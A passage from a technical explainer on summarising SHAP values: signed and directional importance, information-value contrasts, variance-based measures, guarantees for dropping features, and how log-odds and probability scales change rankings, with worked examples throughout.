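| Longitude | 0.099 | −0.574 | −0.606 to −0.541 | Negative | 0.979 |
| House age | 0.081 | 0.146 | 0.133 to 0.158 | Positive | 0.968 |

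Average occupancy ranks second but has no clear linear direction. A U-shaped effect could explain this, but so could outliers. The dataset includes a few districts with hundreds of residents per household, and such extreme values can flatten a slope and make it unstable even if the output falls steadily over the normal range. A dependence plot would show whether the effect is U-shaped.

### Where the φ-table loses a feature

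Kim and colleagues' example of a U-shaped feature that outranks a linear one also shows what the table does with such a feature. The model is

f = X₁² − 1 + X₂

with independent standard normal features, and mean absolute SHAP is 0.97 for X₁ and 0.80 for X₂.

Because the features are independent with variance 1, the slope for X₁ is the average of X₁ × f, or X₁³ − X₁ + X₁X₂. All three terms average zero, so the slope is 0. The slope for X₂ is 1. The variance of f is 2 + 1 = 3, so the rescaled coefficients are 0 and 1/√3 = 0.58, and fidelity is 1/3. The table therefore correctly lists the most important feature as ambiguous, and the low fidelity shows that the regression misses most of what the model does.

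The table becomes misleading if X₁ averages 0.1 instead of 0. The effect is still U-shaped with its lowest point at 0, and 46% of rows are on the side where the output falls as X₁ rises. But the rescaled coefficient is 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.018 for 10,000 rows, so the table would list the direction as positive. More rows make this error more likely, because even a tiny slope becomes statistically significant with enough data. The remaining warning is the fidelity, which is still only 0.34.

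### How well the φ-table performed

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data that included two linear features, a symmetric nonlinear feature, an interacting pair and a noise feature. Over 100 repetitions, the table always gave the linear features the right sign. When a feature had no direction, the table gave it a strong one 7% of the time. More than half of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction, so putting a plus or minus on every bar would often have been wrong.

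They then kept the inputs of seven real datasets, generated the outcomes from a known formula, and compared the coefficients from a sample of rows with those from the full data. On six datasets, the signs matched 91–100% of the time and the 95% intervals contained the full-data coefficient at least 97% of the time. On the California data, both figures were 75%.

With the original outcomes, the share of top features with a clear direction ranged from 64% for bike rentals to 100% for aircraft noise and power-plant output. A table's fidelity did not always match its stability. The bike-rental table had a fidelity of only 0.40 but a stability of 0.89, while the California table had a fidelity of 0.78 and a stability of 0.64. A table can fit well and still be unstable when two features are nearly interchangeable, because the regression can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of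 fit.

Selecting more features can also make direction less clear. On air-quality data, going from three features to five barely changed fidelity but reduced the share with a clear direction from 93% to 71%. Each coefficient describes a feature's effect with the other selected features held fixed, so its meaning depends on which features are selected.

This is also why the intervals need care. They are calculated as if the analyst had chosen the features in advance, when the same data may have determined the ranking. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a full treatment would have to account for the selection. Their first version, posted in December 2025 as the φ-test, attempted a correction that assumed the model's output was a linear function plus random normal noise. But a fitted model's output is an exact function of its inputs, so whatever the regression misses is curvature, interactions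 and omitted features rather than random noise. A simpler safeguard, which the first version also used in its experiments, is to select the features on half the rows and fit the regression on the other half.

### Contrasting defaulters with non-defaulters

Sudjianto and Burakov summarise signed values in a different way, by comparing cases with different outcomes. Their starting point is the evidence that a feature adds for one applicant:

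Wⱼ(x) = log odds of default given the whole record − log odds given everything except feature j

For example, if learning an applicant's card balances raises the probability of default from 10% to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25 and the evidence is log 2.25 = 0.81. They treat closely related fields, such as balance, limit and the share of the limit in use, as one feature. The conditional information value is then

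IVⱼ = average of Wⱼ among defaulters − average of Wⱼ among non-defaulters

In the earlier one-feature example, the probability of default is 0.8 for half of applicants and 0.2 for the rest. The evidence is +1.39 for the first group and −1.39 for the second, so it averages zero over all applicants. But 80% of defaulters have the positive value and 80% of non-defaulters have the negative one, so the evidence averages +0.83 among defaulters and −0.83 among non-defaulters. Subtracting the second average from the first gives 1.66. The values don't cancel because the subtraction reverses the sign for non-defaulters, whose evidence is mostly negative.

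This contrast can never be negative. With a single feature, it equals

IV = Σ (p₁ − p₀) × log(p₁/p₀)

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of defaulters and non-defaulters with a given value, and the sum runs over all values. If a value is more common among defaulters, both factors are positive. If it is less common, both are negative, so their product is still positive. With more features, Sudjianto and Burakov make the comparison among people who share the rest of the record. There, the average evidence cannot be negative for defaulters or positive for non-defaulters, so the difference cannot be negative either.

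For the same reason, the contrast does not show direction. If the feature in the example lowered the probability of default from 0.8 to 0.2, the contrast would still be 1.66. It is another measure of importance, based on how informative a feature is about the outcome.

These values don't generally add up to the information in the whole record. If two features are exact copies, each adds nothing once we know the other, so both score zero. Averaging over the orders in which features can be revealed solves this, as it does in SHAP. If we reveal an applicant's features one at a time, the evidence from all the steps sums to the same total in any order, and only the split between features changes. Averaging the split over every order keeps the total, and so does averaging over defaulters or non-defaulters. The features' scores therefore sum to the difference between the two groups' average log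 odds.

The table shows the results from the credit simulation. The columns may not sum exactly because of rounding.

| Feature | Known alone | Known last | Averaged over orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit | 1.43 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Delinquency | 1.51 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| File age | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Credit seeking | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Instalment debt | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Public records | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
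| Total | 4.56 | 1.43 | 2.51 |

Only the last column matches the whole record's information value of 2.51. Instalment debt looks informative on its own but adds almost nothing to the other features. File age is more informative when we know the rest of the record, because its effect reverses with credit use and largely cancels out without that context.

Analysts can apply the same contrast to ordinary SHAP values in log odds, and the results still sum to the difference in average log odds between the classes. But individual results can be negative for two reasons. Ordinary SHAP averages log odds directly, whereas Sudjianto and Burakov average probabilities first, and a fitted model may not match the data. For a linear model, the contrast is the feature's weight times the difference between its averages in the two classes. As in the earlier treatment example, a negative score therefore doesn't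 mean the model has the feature's effect wrong.

### Matching the summary to the effect

When only a handful of features are important, dependence plots are the best choice because they show the shape of each effect without assuming one. When there are hundreds, the correlation between each feature's values and its SHAP values is a useful filter. If an important feature's correlation is close to +1 or −1, the analyst can add the sign to its bar; otherwise, the feature is worth plotting. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, works better when the feature has outliers or when its effect keeps the same direction but is strongly curved.

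| Shape of the effect | What to report with mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|
| Steady rise or fall | Sign of the correlation |
| Roughly linear, with high fidelity and stability | φ-table coefficient and interval |
| Feature that is only 0 or 1 | Average SHAP value at 1 minus the average at 0 |
| U-shaped | Dependence plot, or separate slopes on each side of the turning point |
| Reverses between groups | Correlation within each group, using the group's own background |

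The filter can miss a reversal in a small group, as it did for age, where the correlation was 0.98. If a particular group matters, such as patients with a known variant, checking it separately is safer, whatever the overall correlation. For a single person, the most reliable check is to change the feature, run the model again and see which way the prediction moves.

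## What else does the average conceal, and is a low-ranked feature safe to drop?

Even with a direction attached, mean absolute SHAP doesn't show how a feature's influence is spread across rows. A feature can score 0.5 by moving every prediction by 0.5, or by moving one prediction in a hundred by 25 and the others by about 0.25.

### Other summaries of the same SHAP values

Okeson and colleagues compare the mean absolute SHAP value with three alternatives. The range is a feature's largest SHAP value minus its smallest. The typical range is the 95th percentile minus the 5th, which leaves out the extremes. Frequency in the top three is the share of rows in which the feature's absolute SHAP value is among the three largest. Another option is the root mean square, the square root of the mean squared SHAP value.

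To compare them, we add a third independent feature, C, to the running example. The model is now A + 10B + 20C, and C is 1 in only 1% of rows. The SHAP values of A and B stay the same. The table uses the top two features because all three would always be in the top three.

| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Root mean square | 0.50 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
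| Range | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Typical range | 1 | 0 or 10 | 0 |
| Frequency in the top two | at least 99% | at least 99% | 1% |

Under the root mean square, B's lead over A grows from 1.9 times to about 4.4 times, and C moves from last place to second. C ranks first by range, but its typical range is 0 because C is 1 in fewer than 5% of rows. B is 1 in about 5% of rows, so its typical range is 0 if the share in the explained rows is slightly below 5%, and 10 if it is slightly above.

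Dibaeinia and Sinha (2023), in *CIMLA*, argue for using the root mean square of SHAP values. Their software compares gene regulation between groups of cells, such as those from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. They point out that in a linear model whose features are independent and have a variance of 1, the root mean square equals the size of the feature's coefficient. Mean absolute SHAP equals that size times the feature's average distance from its mean. After rescaling to a variance of 1, that distance is 1 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.20 for C, so mean absolute SHAP gives rarer features lower scores for the same size of coefficient.

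Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. A bank that wants to know what moves the typical applicant's score can reasonably use mean absolute SHAP. If it is worried about occasional large swings, the root mean square or the range is better.

The choice of summary also changes feature rankings on real data. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. Capital gain had a mean absolute SHAP of 0.73 but was in the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. In a survival model trained on a health survey, red and white blood cell counts both had large ranges, but only the white cell count had a large typical range, so the influence of the red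 cell count may come from a few outliers.

These alternatives also have weaknesses. The range can only grow as an analyst explains more rows, so ranges from samples of different sizes aren't comparable. Frequency in the top three ignores how far a feature moves the output, and it can change when somebody adds an unrelated feature to the model.

In their study of reward models, Verhoeven and colleagues use another rank-based score, the harmonic mean rank. They rank groups of related features within each row, average the reciprocals of each group's ranks, and take the reciprocal of that average. A group that ranks first in half the rows and tenth in the rest scores 1/0.55 = 1.8, which puts it ahead of a group that always ranks third. Its ordinary average rank would be 5.5, which would put it behind. The harmonic mean therefore gives a better score to groups that are sometimes the most important,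 without being dominated by a few very large SHAP values.

They also sum the signed SHAP values of a group's features within each row before taking the absolute value. If two features in a group contribute +1 and −1 to a prediction, the group's net contribution is 0, but adding the two features' bars from an ordinary chart would count it as 2.

### What developers did with four rankings

Okeson and colleagues ran a second study with seven of the ten developers they had first interviewed. Each spent about an hour with two notebooks about the same model, either the census model or the health model. The first notebook contained the usual bar chart of mean absolute SHAP, a beeswarm plot and dependence plots. The second added bar charts for the range, the typical range and the frequency in the top three. With each notebook, the developers described what the model had learned, how they would explain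 it to a non-specialist, and how they would start debugging it.

Five of the seven participants looked for features whose ranks differed between charts. One of them traced capital gain's high mean to outliers. Another developer looked more closely at blood pressure after seeing the frequency chart and found patients with a diastolic pressure below 20, so low that the values were probably missing or mistyped. Most participants had based their answers on a few top features when using the first notebook, but they became less certain with the second, and one said the extra charts had "broadened my confidence intervals". Several worried about the time it would take to compare four charts in everyday work.

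The beeswarm plot was in both notebooks, so the extra charts mostly drew attention to information that was already there. But everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the discoveries may have come from taking a second look. The study also didn't measure whether the developers' answers became more accurate.

Three participants became more confident about features that ranked highly on several charts. Agreement between the charts is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four summarise the same SHAP values and would share any error in them.

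### Mean squared SHAP and the variance of the output

In the original A + 10B model, the mean squared SHAP values are 0.25 and 4.75. Their sum, 5, equals the variance of the model's output because the model is a sum of independent features. If features interact, the mean squares add up to less than the variance.

Sensitivity analysis, which studies how a model's inputs affect its output, provides a way to calculate how much. Herren and colleagues explain that the field typically deals with simulations from physics and engineering that are slow to run but have few inputs, while machine-learning models are quick to run and may have hundreds.

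One of its main tools is the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which splits a model into a constant, an effect for each feature, an effect for each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ f_S(x)

The sum runs over every non-empty set of features S. We find the effect f_S by averaging the output over the features outside S, then subtracting the constant and the effects of all smaller sets within S. If the features are independent, the effects are uncorrelated, so their variances σ²_S add up to the variance of the output.

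Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, describe how the SHAP value fits in. It divides each effect equally among the features involved:

φᵢ = Σ f_S(x) / |S|

where the sum runs over the sets that contain i. Squaring this and averaging over rows gives, for independent features,

mean squared SHAP = Σ σ²_S / |S|²

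Each feature in a two-way interaction therefore gets only a quarter of its variance, and the other half goes to nobody.

The Shapley effect, a measure from sensitivity analysis, avoids this loss by applying Shapley's formula to the variance. With independent features, it equals Σ σ²_S / |S|, so the features' scores sum to the full variance. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, set out the link between the two approaches. Squaring the gap between v(S) and the average prediction, then averaging over rows, gives the variance that S explains. The Shapley effect divides this variance among the features, whereas mean squared SHAP divides the credit for each prediction first and then squares each feature's share.

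Suppose a model outputs X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where the three features are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. The interaction between X₂ and X₃ accounts for 4 of the 5 units of variance in the output.

| Measure | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean squared SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley effect | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| First-order Sobol' index | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
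| Total Sobol' index | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

The Sobol' indices in the last two rows are standard measures in sensitivity analysis, given here in units of variance. The first-order index counts only a feature's own effect, and the total index also counts its interactions with other features. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) notes that the Shapley effect always lies between the two when inputs are independent. Mean squared SHAP lies between the first-order index and the Shapley effect. This ordering can fail when features are dependent, and *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) notes that some definitions then produce negative variance components.

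For an analyst who wants to drop a feature, the relevant measure is the total index, which is the mean squared error of the best approximation to the model's output that doesn't use the feature. In this model, that error is 4 without X₂ and 1 without X₁, although the two features have equal SHAP scores.

### A score of zero for a feature that determines the output

Mean absolute SHAP can be even more misleading when features are dependent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a model whose output clearly depends on a feature, even though that feature's interventional SHAP value is zero for every row that could actually occur. Their data lie on a ring in the plane of two features.

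The problem also occurs in a case small enough to check by hand. Suppose the data contains only four kinds of row, all equally common, at the top, bottom, left and right of a ring, and the model is X₁(1 − 4X₂²).

| X₁ | X₂ | Output | SHAP value of X₁ | SHAP value of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output equals X₁ in every row, yet X₁ has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0 and all the attribution goes to X₂. An analyst who kept only X₂ couldn't distinguish the first row, where the output is 1, from the second, where it is −1.

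The cause is the model's behavior on combinations that never occur. The average output is 0. To explain the first row, the interventional rule sets X₁ to 1 and takes X₂ from each of the four rows. Two of the resulting combinations occur in the data and give 1. The other two, where both features are nonzero, give −3, so the average falls to −1. Learning X₁ first therefore lowers the expected output by 1. Learning X₂ first leaves it at 0, and learning X₁ then raises it by 1, so the two changes from learning X₁ cancel.

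Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples with linear programming, an optimisation method that works here because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. They required a feature's SHAP values to be zero on all the real data, then searched for the model outputs that depended most strongly on that feature. A trained model is unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation by accident. But ordinary training doesn't control a model's outputs for impossible combinations of feature values, so a partial cancellation could still push a useful feature down the ranking. Someone could also design a cancellation deliberately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work by Slack and others that exploited the same weakness to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

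### Shuffling the columns

As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data independently before computing SHAP values. Each feature keeps the same set of values but loses its relationship with the other features. They call the resulting distribution the extended distribution. The analyst uses the shuffled table for both the explained rows and the background.

In the ring example, shuffling creates rows in which both features are nonzero. These rows make up a quarter of the shuffled data, and X₁ has a SHAP value of +2 or −2 in each. The mean absolute SHAP value of X₁ therefore rises from 0 to 0.5, the same as that of X₂.

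Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove two main results about the extended distribution. First, a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout it exactly when the model's output doesn't depend on that feature anywhere in it. The second result covers small scores. Suppose the model has M features and its output is between 0 and 1. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP on the extended distribution is at most ε, some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error of at most

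M² × ε

Their proofs use Lie algebras, a tool for studying operations whose order matters. But shuffled features are independent, so the functional ANOVA gives a shorter proof of the second result. The error from dropping the feature is its total index, the sum of σ²_S over every set that contains it. No set has more than M features, so mean squared SHAP is at least the total index divided by M². Because the output is between 0 and 1, the absolute value of each SHAP value is at most 1, so its square is no larger than its absolute value. The total index is therefore at most M² times mean absolute SHAP.

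This guarantee is often too weak to use. Always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(4M²). This threshold is 0.0025 for 10 features and 0.00028 for 30.

For boosted trees, the same argument gives a much better bound. The raw score of trees with depth D contains no interaction among more than D features, so we can replace M with D. We can also use mean squared SHAP directly, which removes the need for an output between 0 and 1. Taking square roots gives

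root mean square change in raw score ≤ D × root mean square SHAP

For trees of depth 6 and a feature whose root mean square SHAP value is 0.01 on the shuffled data, the change is at most 0.06 log odds, however many features the model has.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a version for KernelSHAP. It adds a term to ε for the gap between KernelSHAP's results on a finite sample and the values they approach as the sample grows. The result holds even if KernelSHAP estimates the true SHAP values inaccurately. But the proof treats KernelSHAP as a plain weighted regression, so analysts should turn off the default setting that gives all but ten features a value of zero in each row.

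### What the guarantee leaves out

The error bound limits the average error over shuffled rows, and the error on real rows can be much larger. Suppose two features are always identical and have 1,000 equally common values. Then only one shuffled row in a thousand has a combination that could occur in real data. If all the error fell on those rows, the mean squared error on real data would be 1,000 times the average over the shuffled data.

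The guarantee also applies only to the existing model. It compares the model's output with that of another function, such as the model averaged over all values of the dropped feature. A model trained from scratch without the feature may behave quite differently, and could be more or less accurate. A measure such as SAGE has the advantage of using the true outcomes, which the theorem does not.

Analysts usually want to drop many features at once. For independent features, the total error is at most the sum of the individual errors, so removing 50 features could cause up to 50 times as much error as removing one. Dropping features in stages and recomputing the scores each time is safer than dropping the bottom half of a single ranking.

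A high score doesn't mean that a feature is necessary, either. If a model uses only one of two identical features, that feature may rank near the top, yet a model retrained without it can use the copy and perform just as well. The copy scores zero and is safe to drop from the current model, but it becomes valuable if the analyst removes the first feature.

Shuffling is therefore useful for checking a feature that an analyst plans to drop, but it doesn't improve the ranking in general. Scores on shuffled data include the model's behavior on impossible combinations of feature values, which is often irrelevant to how it treats real cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating features. They also found that scientists are cautious about discarding features this way and mostly use mean absolute SHAP to choose top features for further study. The most direct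 test is to retrain the model without the candidate features and compare its errors on held-out data with those of the original model.

### Do SHAP ranks predict the effect of an intervention?

Retraining a large language model is rarely practical, but researchers can change its internal activity and observe the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this in their study of the features that a sparse autoencoder found in GPT-2. Besides studying signs, they tested whether the features with the largest SHAP scores had the largest effects.

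This test used the same experiment of increasing 116 features one at a time, but measured only how far GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved, regardless of direction. For the logistic regression that classifies film reviews, SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of these effects, compared with 0.10 for the regression's raw weights. For a small neural network trained on the same task, the SHAP correlation was 0.28. Both SHAP correlations remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

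A correlation of 0.26 is too weak to justify dropping features, since the SHAP ranks account for only about 7% of the variation in the effect ranks. The correlation also depends on which features one tests. When Xie and Al-Moubayed drew ten random samples of 20 features, the correlation for the logistic regression again averaged 0.26, but none of the results in the repeated tests was significant after correction, mostly because samples of 20 features give too little statistical power.

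The study's global score is the absolute value of the signed mean SHAP, not the mean absolute SHAP. For a linear model, the signed mean is the feature's weight times the chance difference between the feature's mean in the explained rows and its mean in the background. The typical size of that difference is proportional to the feature's standard deviation, so the score is roughly the root mean square SHAP multiplied by a random number that varies between features. This noise would tend to weaken the correlation, so mean absolute SHAP might well have done better.

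Other explanation methods agreed with SHAP more than any of them agreed with the measured effects. On the neural network, SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.62 with integrated gradients, a method that averages the model's slope along a path from a baseline to the input. But integrated gradients had a correlation of only 0.28 with the measured effects. When two methods produce similar rankings, they may both be missing the same effects.

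Xie and Al-Moubayed removed features from individual reviews and tested how well each review's own SHAP values and the global scores predicted the size of the effects. Among features active in a review, the global scores had an average correlation of +0.29 for the logistic regression, against +0.20 for the review's own values, a difference that could be due to chance. For the neural network, the global scores did clearly better, at +0.37 against +0.08. So averaging can preserve information about a feature's importance even when it loses the direction of its effect. When inactive features were included, the review's own values did far better for the logistic regression, at +0.41 against −0.27. But most features are inactive in any one review, so removing them does nothing, and a review's own SHAP values partly reflect which features are active.

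A final experiment used pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When the researchers added a short clause with a sentiment word, SHAP values from the edited sentence ranked a feature whose activation had changed above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentiment word, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each changing too little to detect. If so, a group of low-ranked features can matter even when no single one appears to, and researchers should test removing them together as well as one at a time.

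## Why do raw scores and probabilities give different rankings for the same model?

The scores so far for A + 10B, 0.50 for A and 0.95 for B, are in log odds. If we explain the same model's probabilities, using the same rows and background, the scores are 0.110 for A and 0.037 for B, so the ranking reverses.

Raw scores and probabilities can rank features differently because a feature's rank depends on the size of the changes it makes, and the logistic function shrinks some changes far more than others. A small change in the raw score changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99. The order of the predictions stays the same, since a row with a higher raw score always has a higher probability.

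The curve also makes features interact. In log odds, A adds 1 whatever the value of B. In probability, A adds 0.231 when B is 0, but only 0.00003 when B is 1, because the probability is then already 0.99995. A model that is additive in log odds is therefore not additive in probability, so we have to recompute the SHAP values from the value function.

### The running example in probabilities

The logistic function turns the four possible scores, 0, 1, 10 and 11, into probabilities of 0.500, 0.731, 0.99995 and 0.99998. Weighting these by the shares of rows gives an average of 0.635. The averages when we know one feature are

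| What is known | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.635 |
| A is 0 | 0.525 |
| A is 1 | 0.745 |
| B is 0 | 0.616 |
| B is 1 | 1.000 |

The row where both features are 0 has a probability of 0.500. Learning A first lowers the expected probability from 0.635 to 0.525, a change of −0.110. Learning A after B lowers it from 0.616 to 0.500, a change of −0.116. The SHAP value of A is the average of these changes, −0.113. For B, the two changes are −0.019 and −0.025, so its SHAP value is −0.022. The two SHAP values sum to −0.135, which is 0.500 − 0.635.

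The same steps for the other rows give

| A | B | Share of rows | Probability | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 0.500 | −0.113 | −0.022 |
| 1 | 0 | 47.5% | 0.731 | +0.113 | −0.016 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 1.000 | −0.055 | +0.420 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% | 1.000 | +0.055 | +0.310 |

Mean absolute SHAP is then 0.95 × 0.113 + 0.05 × 0.055 = 0.110 for A. For B it is 0.475 × (0.022 + 0.016) + 0.025 × (0.420 + 0.310) = 0.037.

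B still has by far the larger SHAP value in the rows where it is 1, but those rows are rare and its effect there can no longer make up for that. A short formula shows why. Suppose a feature is 1 in a share q of rows and 0 in the rest, is independent of the other features, and always moves the output in the same direction. If switching it from 0 to 1 changes the output by Δ on average, its SHAP value averages (1 − q)Δ in the rows where it is 1 and −qΔ in the others. Therefore

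mean absolute SHAP = 2q(1 − q) × Δ

The frequency factor 2q(1 − q) is 0.5 for A and 0.095 for B on both scales, so only Δ changes. In log odds, Δ is 1 for A and 10 for B, which gives scores of 0.50 and 0.95. In probability, Δ is 0.22 for A and 0.38 for B, which gives scores of 0.110 and 0.037. To match A's probability score, B would have to raise the probability by 1.16 on average, which is impossible because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. Replacing the 10 in the model with 100 would raise B's log-odds score to 9.5 but leave its probability score at 0.037.

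Explaining probabilities doesn't always demote rare features, though. Suppose we subtract 5 from every raw score, as we might for a rarer outcome such as fraud. The log-odds SHAP values stay the same, because the constant cancels when we subtract the average. But most rows now have a probability of about 0.01, which A barely changes, while B raises the probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1. In probability, B then scores 0.093 and A scores 0.005. So the ranking in probability depends on the model's intercept, which doesn't affect the ranking in log odds.

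The starting point of the explanation also depends on the output scale. The average score is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.731, but the average probability is 0.635. A row where A is 1 and B is 0 has the average score, so its log-odds SHAP values, +0.5 and −0.5, cancel. Its probability of 0.731 is above average, so its SHAP values in probability sum to +0.096.

### Two features with bell-shaped distributions

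A and B are an extreme pair. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) covers a milder case, a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. The features are rescaled so that each has a mean of 0 and a weight of 1. The raw score is then β₀ + x₁ + x₂, where β₀ is the average score, and the log-odds SHAP values are x₁ and x₂.

The SHAP values in probability require the average of the logistic function over a normal distribution, which has no exact formula. Kumar and Chandran therefore replaced the logistic curve with a very similar one, the cumulative normal distribution Φ, stretched by the square root of λ = 8/π ≈ 2.55. If the raw score has mean m and standard deviation s, the average probability is then

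Φ( m / √(λ + s²) )

This gives all four values of v. Writing σ₁ and σ₂ for the features' standard deviations, they are

v(neither) = Φ( β₀ / √(λ + σ₁² + σ₂²) )

v(x₁) = Φ( (β₀ + x₁) / √(λ + σ₂²) )

v(x₂) = Φ( (β₀ + x₂) / √(λ + σ₁²) )

v(both) = Φ( (β₀ + x₁ + x₂) / √λ )

and the SHAP value of the first feature is ½[v(x₁) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(x₂)].

Suppose β₀ is 0, the standard deviations are 2 and 1, and both features equal 1 in some row. In log odds, each feature gets +1. In probability, the formulas give +0.22 to the first and +0.17 to the second. The first gets more because once we know it, only the feature with the smaller standard deviation is unknown, so we can be fairly confident that the score is positive. If we know only the second, the score could still vary widely, so we can be less confident.

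Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases for each of several settings. They counted how often the two scales disagreed about a SHAP value's sign and about which feature had the largest value. They also divided the first feature's global importance by the second's.

| Average score | Standard deviations | Sign differs | Top feature differs | Importance ratio, log odds | Importance ratio, probability |
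|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 3.53% | 2.00 | 2.19 |
| 0 | 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 6.95% | 2.00 | 2.28 |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 10.71% | 5.53% | 2.00 | 2.18 |

When raw scores vary little, the curve that converts them to probabilities is almost straight over their range, so the two scales agree. The disagreement grows as scores spread into the flat parts of the curve. It is also larger when the average score is 1 rather than 0, except at the largest spreads, where the average makes almost no difference.

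When two features have standard deviations of 5 and 1, their importance ratio rises from 5.0 in log odds to 6.4 in probability, because the wide feature usually pushes the score into a flat part of the curve, where the narrow one has little effect. The wider feature ranked first in every setting tested, so for features like these the scale mostly changes the lengths of the bars, not their order. In the A + 10B model, B's contribution also has the larger standard deviation, 2.2 against 0.5. But that spread comes entirely from rare jumps far beyond the point where the curve flattens, whereas a normal feature takes moderate values most of the time.

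### Why an average value can still get credit

In a linear model, a feature at its mean gets a SHAP value of zero in log odds but can get a positive one in probability. For example, if β₀ is 1, the standard deviations are 2 and 1, and both features are at their means, Kumar and Chandran's formulas give +0.07 to the first feature and +0.02 to the second.

Learning a feature's value shifts the expected score and removes uncertainty about the score. When the value is the feature's mean, the expected score doesn't shift. Removing uncertainty then leaves the average log odds unchanged but still changes the average probability. Around a score of 1, the probability curve is steeper below than above, so an unexpectedly low score lowers the probability more than an equally unexpected high score raises it. Uncertainty therefore lowers the average probability, and learning that a feature is average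 raises it.

When such a feature is slightly below its mean, its SHAP value is negative in log odds and positive in probability. Both signs are correct. An applicant whose income is just under the average has a slightly lower score because of it, but the lender can also rule out a very low income. When β₀ is negative, the effect reverses, and a row at the mean of both features gets negative SHAP values in probability.

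The two scales can disagree on a feature's sign even when the average score is 0, because the other feature can move a row away from the middle of the logistic curve. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the first feature gets 0 in log odds and +0.04 in probability. This is why the signs can differ in 6.45% of cases even though both explanations start from a probability of one half.

### Three procedures that are easy to confuse

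"SHAP values in probability" and "SHAP values in log odds" can each refer to two different calculations. Besides the ordinary log-odds calculation, there are three procedures to distinguish.

**Explaining the probability directly.** As in the running example, we convert every output to a probability first, then average and apply Shapley's formula. This gives the true SHAP values of the probability, but computing them exactly is #P-hard even for logistic regression. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows that even finding the average probability is hard. That average can depend on every combination of the features' values, and 30 binary features have about a billion combinations. The result also holds for naive Bayes classifiers and neural networks with logistic units.

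Rescaling log-odds SHAP values afterwards does not reliably convert them to the probability scale. The crudest method puts each value through the logistic function, which turns +0.5 into 0.62 and −0.5 into 0.38, and these are not contributions to the predicted probability. A more sensible method multiplies all the SHAP values in a row by one factor, so that they sum to the right difference in probability. This fails in the row where A is 1 and B is 0, because the values sum to 0 and no factor can turn that into the required +0.096.

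What does work, approximately, is to rescale separately for each background row. Write z for the raw score and p for the probability. For an explained row x and a background row b, the rule multiplies each log-odds SHAP value by

( p(x) − p(b) ) / ( z(x) − z(b) )

and then averages the results over the background. *Explainable AI for Trees* uses this approach for nonlinear outputs of tree models, such as the model's loss. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extend the rule to chains of models in which one model's output feeds the next. They show a case where rescaling log-odds values to probabilities changes the order of the important features.

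The rescaled values always have the right sum, but they can divide it wrongly between features. Suppose we explain a row with A = 0 and B = 1 against a background row with A = 1 and B = 0. Their scores are 10 and 1, and the log-odds SHAP values are −1 for A and +10 for B. The probabilities differ by 0.269, so the rescaling factor is 0.269/9 = 0.030, which gives −0.03 for A and +0.30 for B. The exact SHAP values for probability are −0.12 and +0.38. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks some of the guarantees of exact Shapley values, and suggest that exact methods or interpretable models may suit high-stakes decisions better.

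SHAP values can be computed by averaging the probabilities first and then taking the log odds of that average. The results are in log odds but differ from the usual SHAP values, which come from averaging the log odds directly. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example in which the raw score is equally likely to be 0 or 4 once we know some of the features. The average log odds is 2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74, and the log odds of 0.74 is only 1.05.

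The table shows what each procedure does to the running example.

| Procedure | Units | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the log odds | Log odds | 0.50 | 0.95 |
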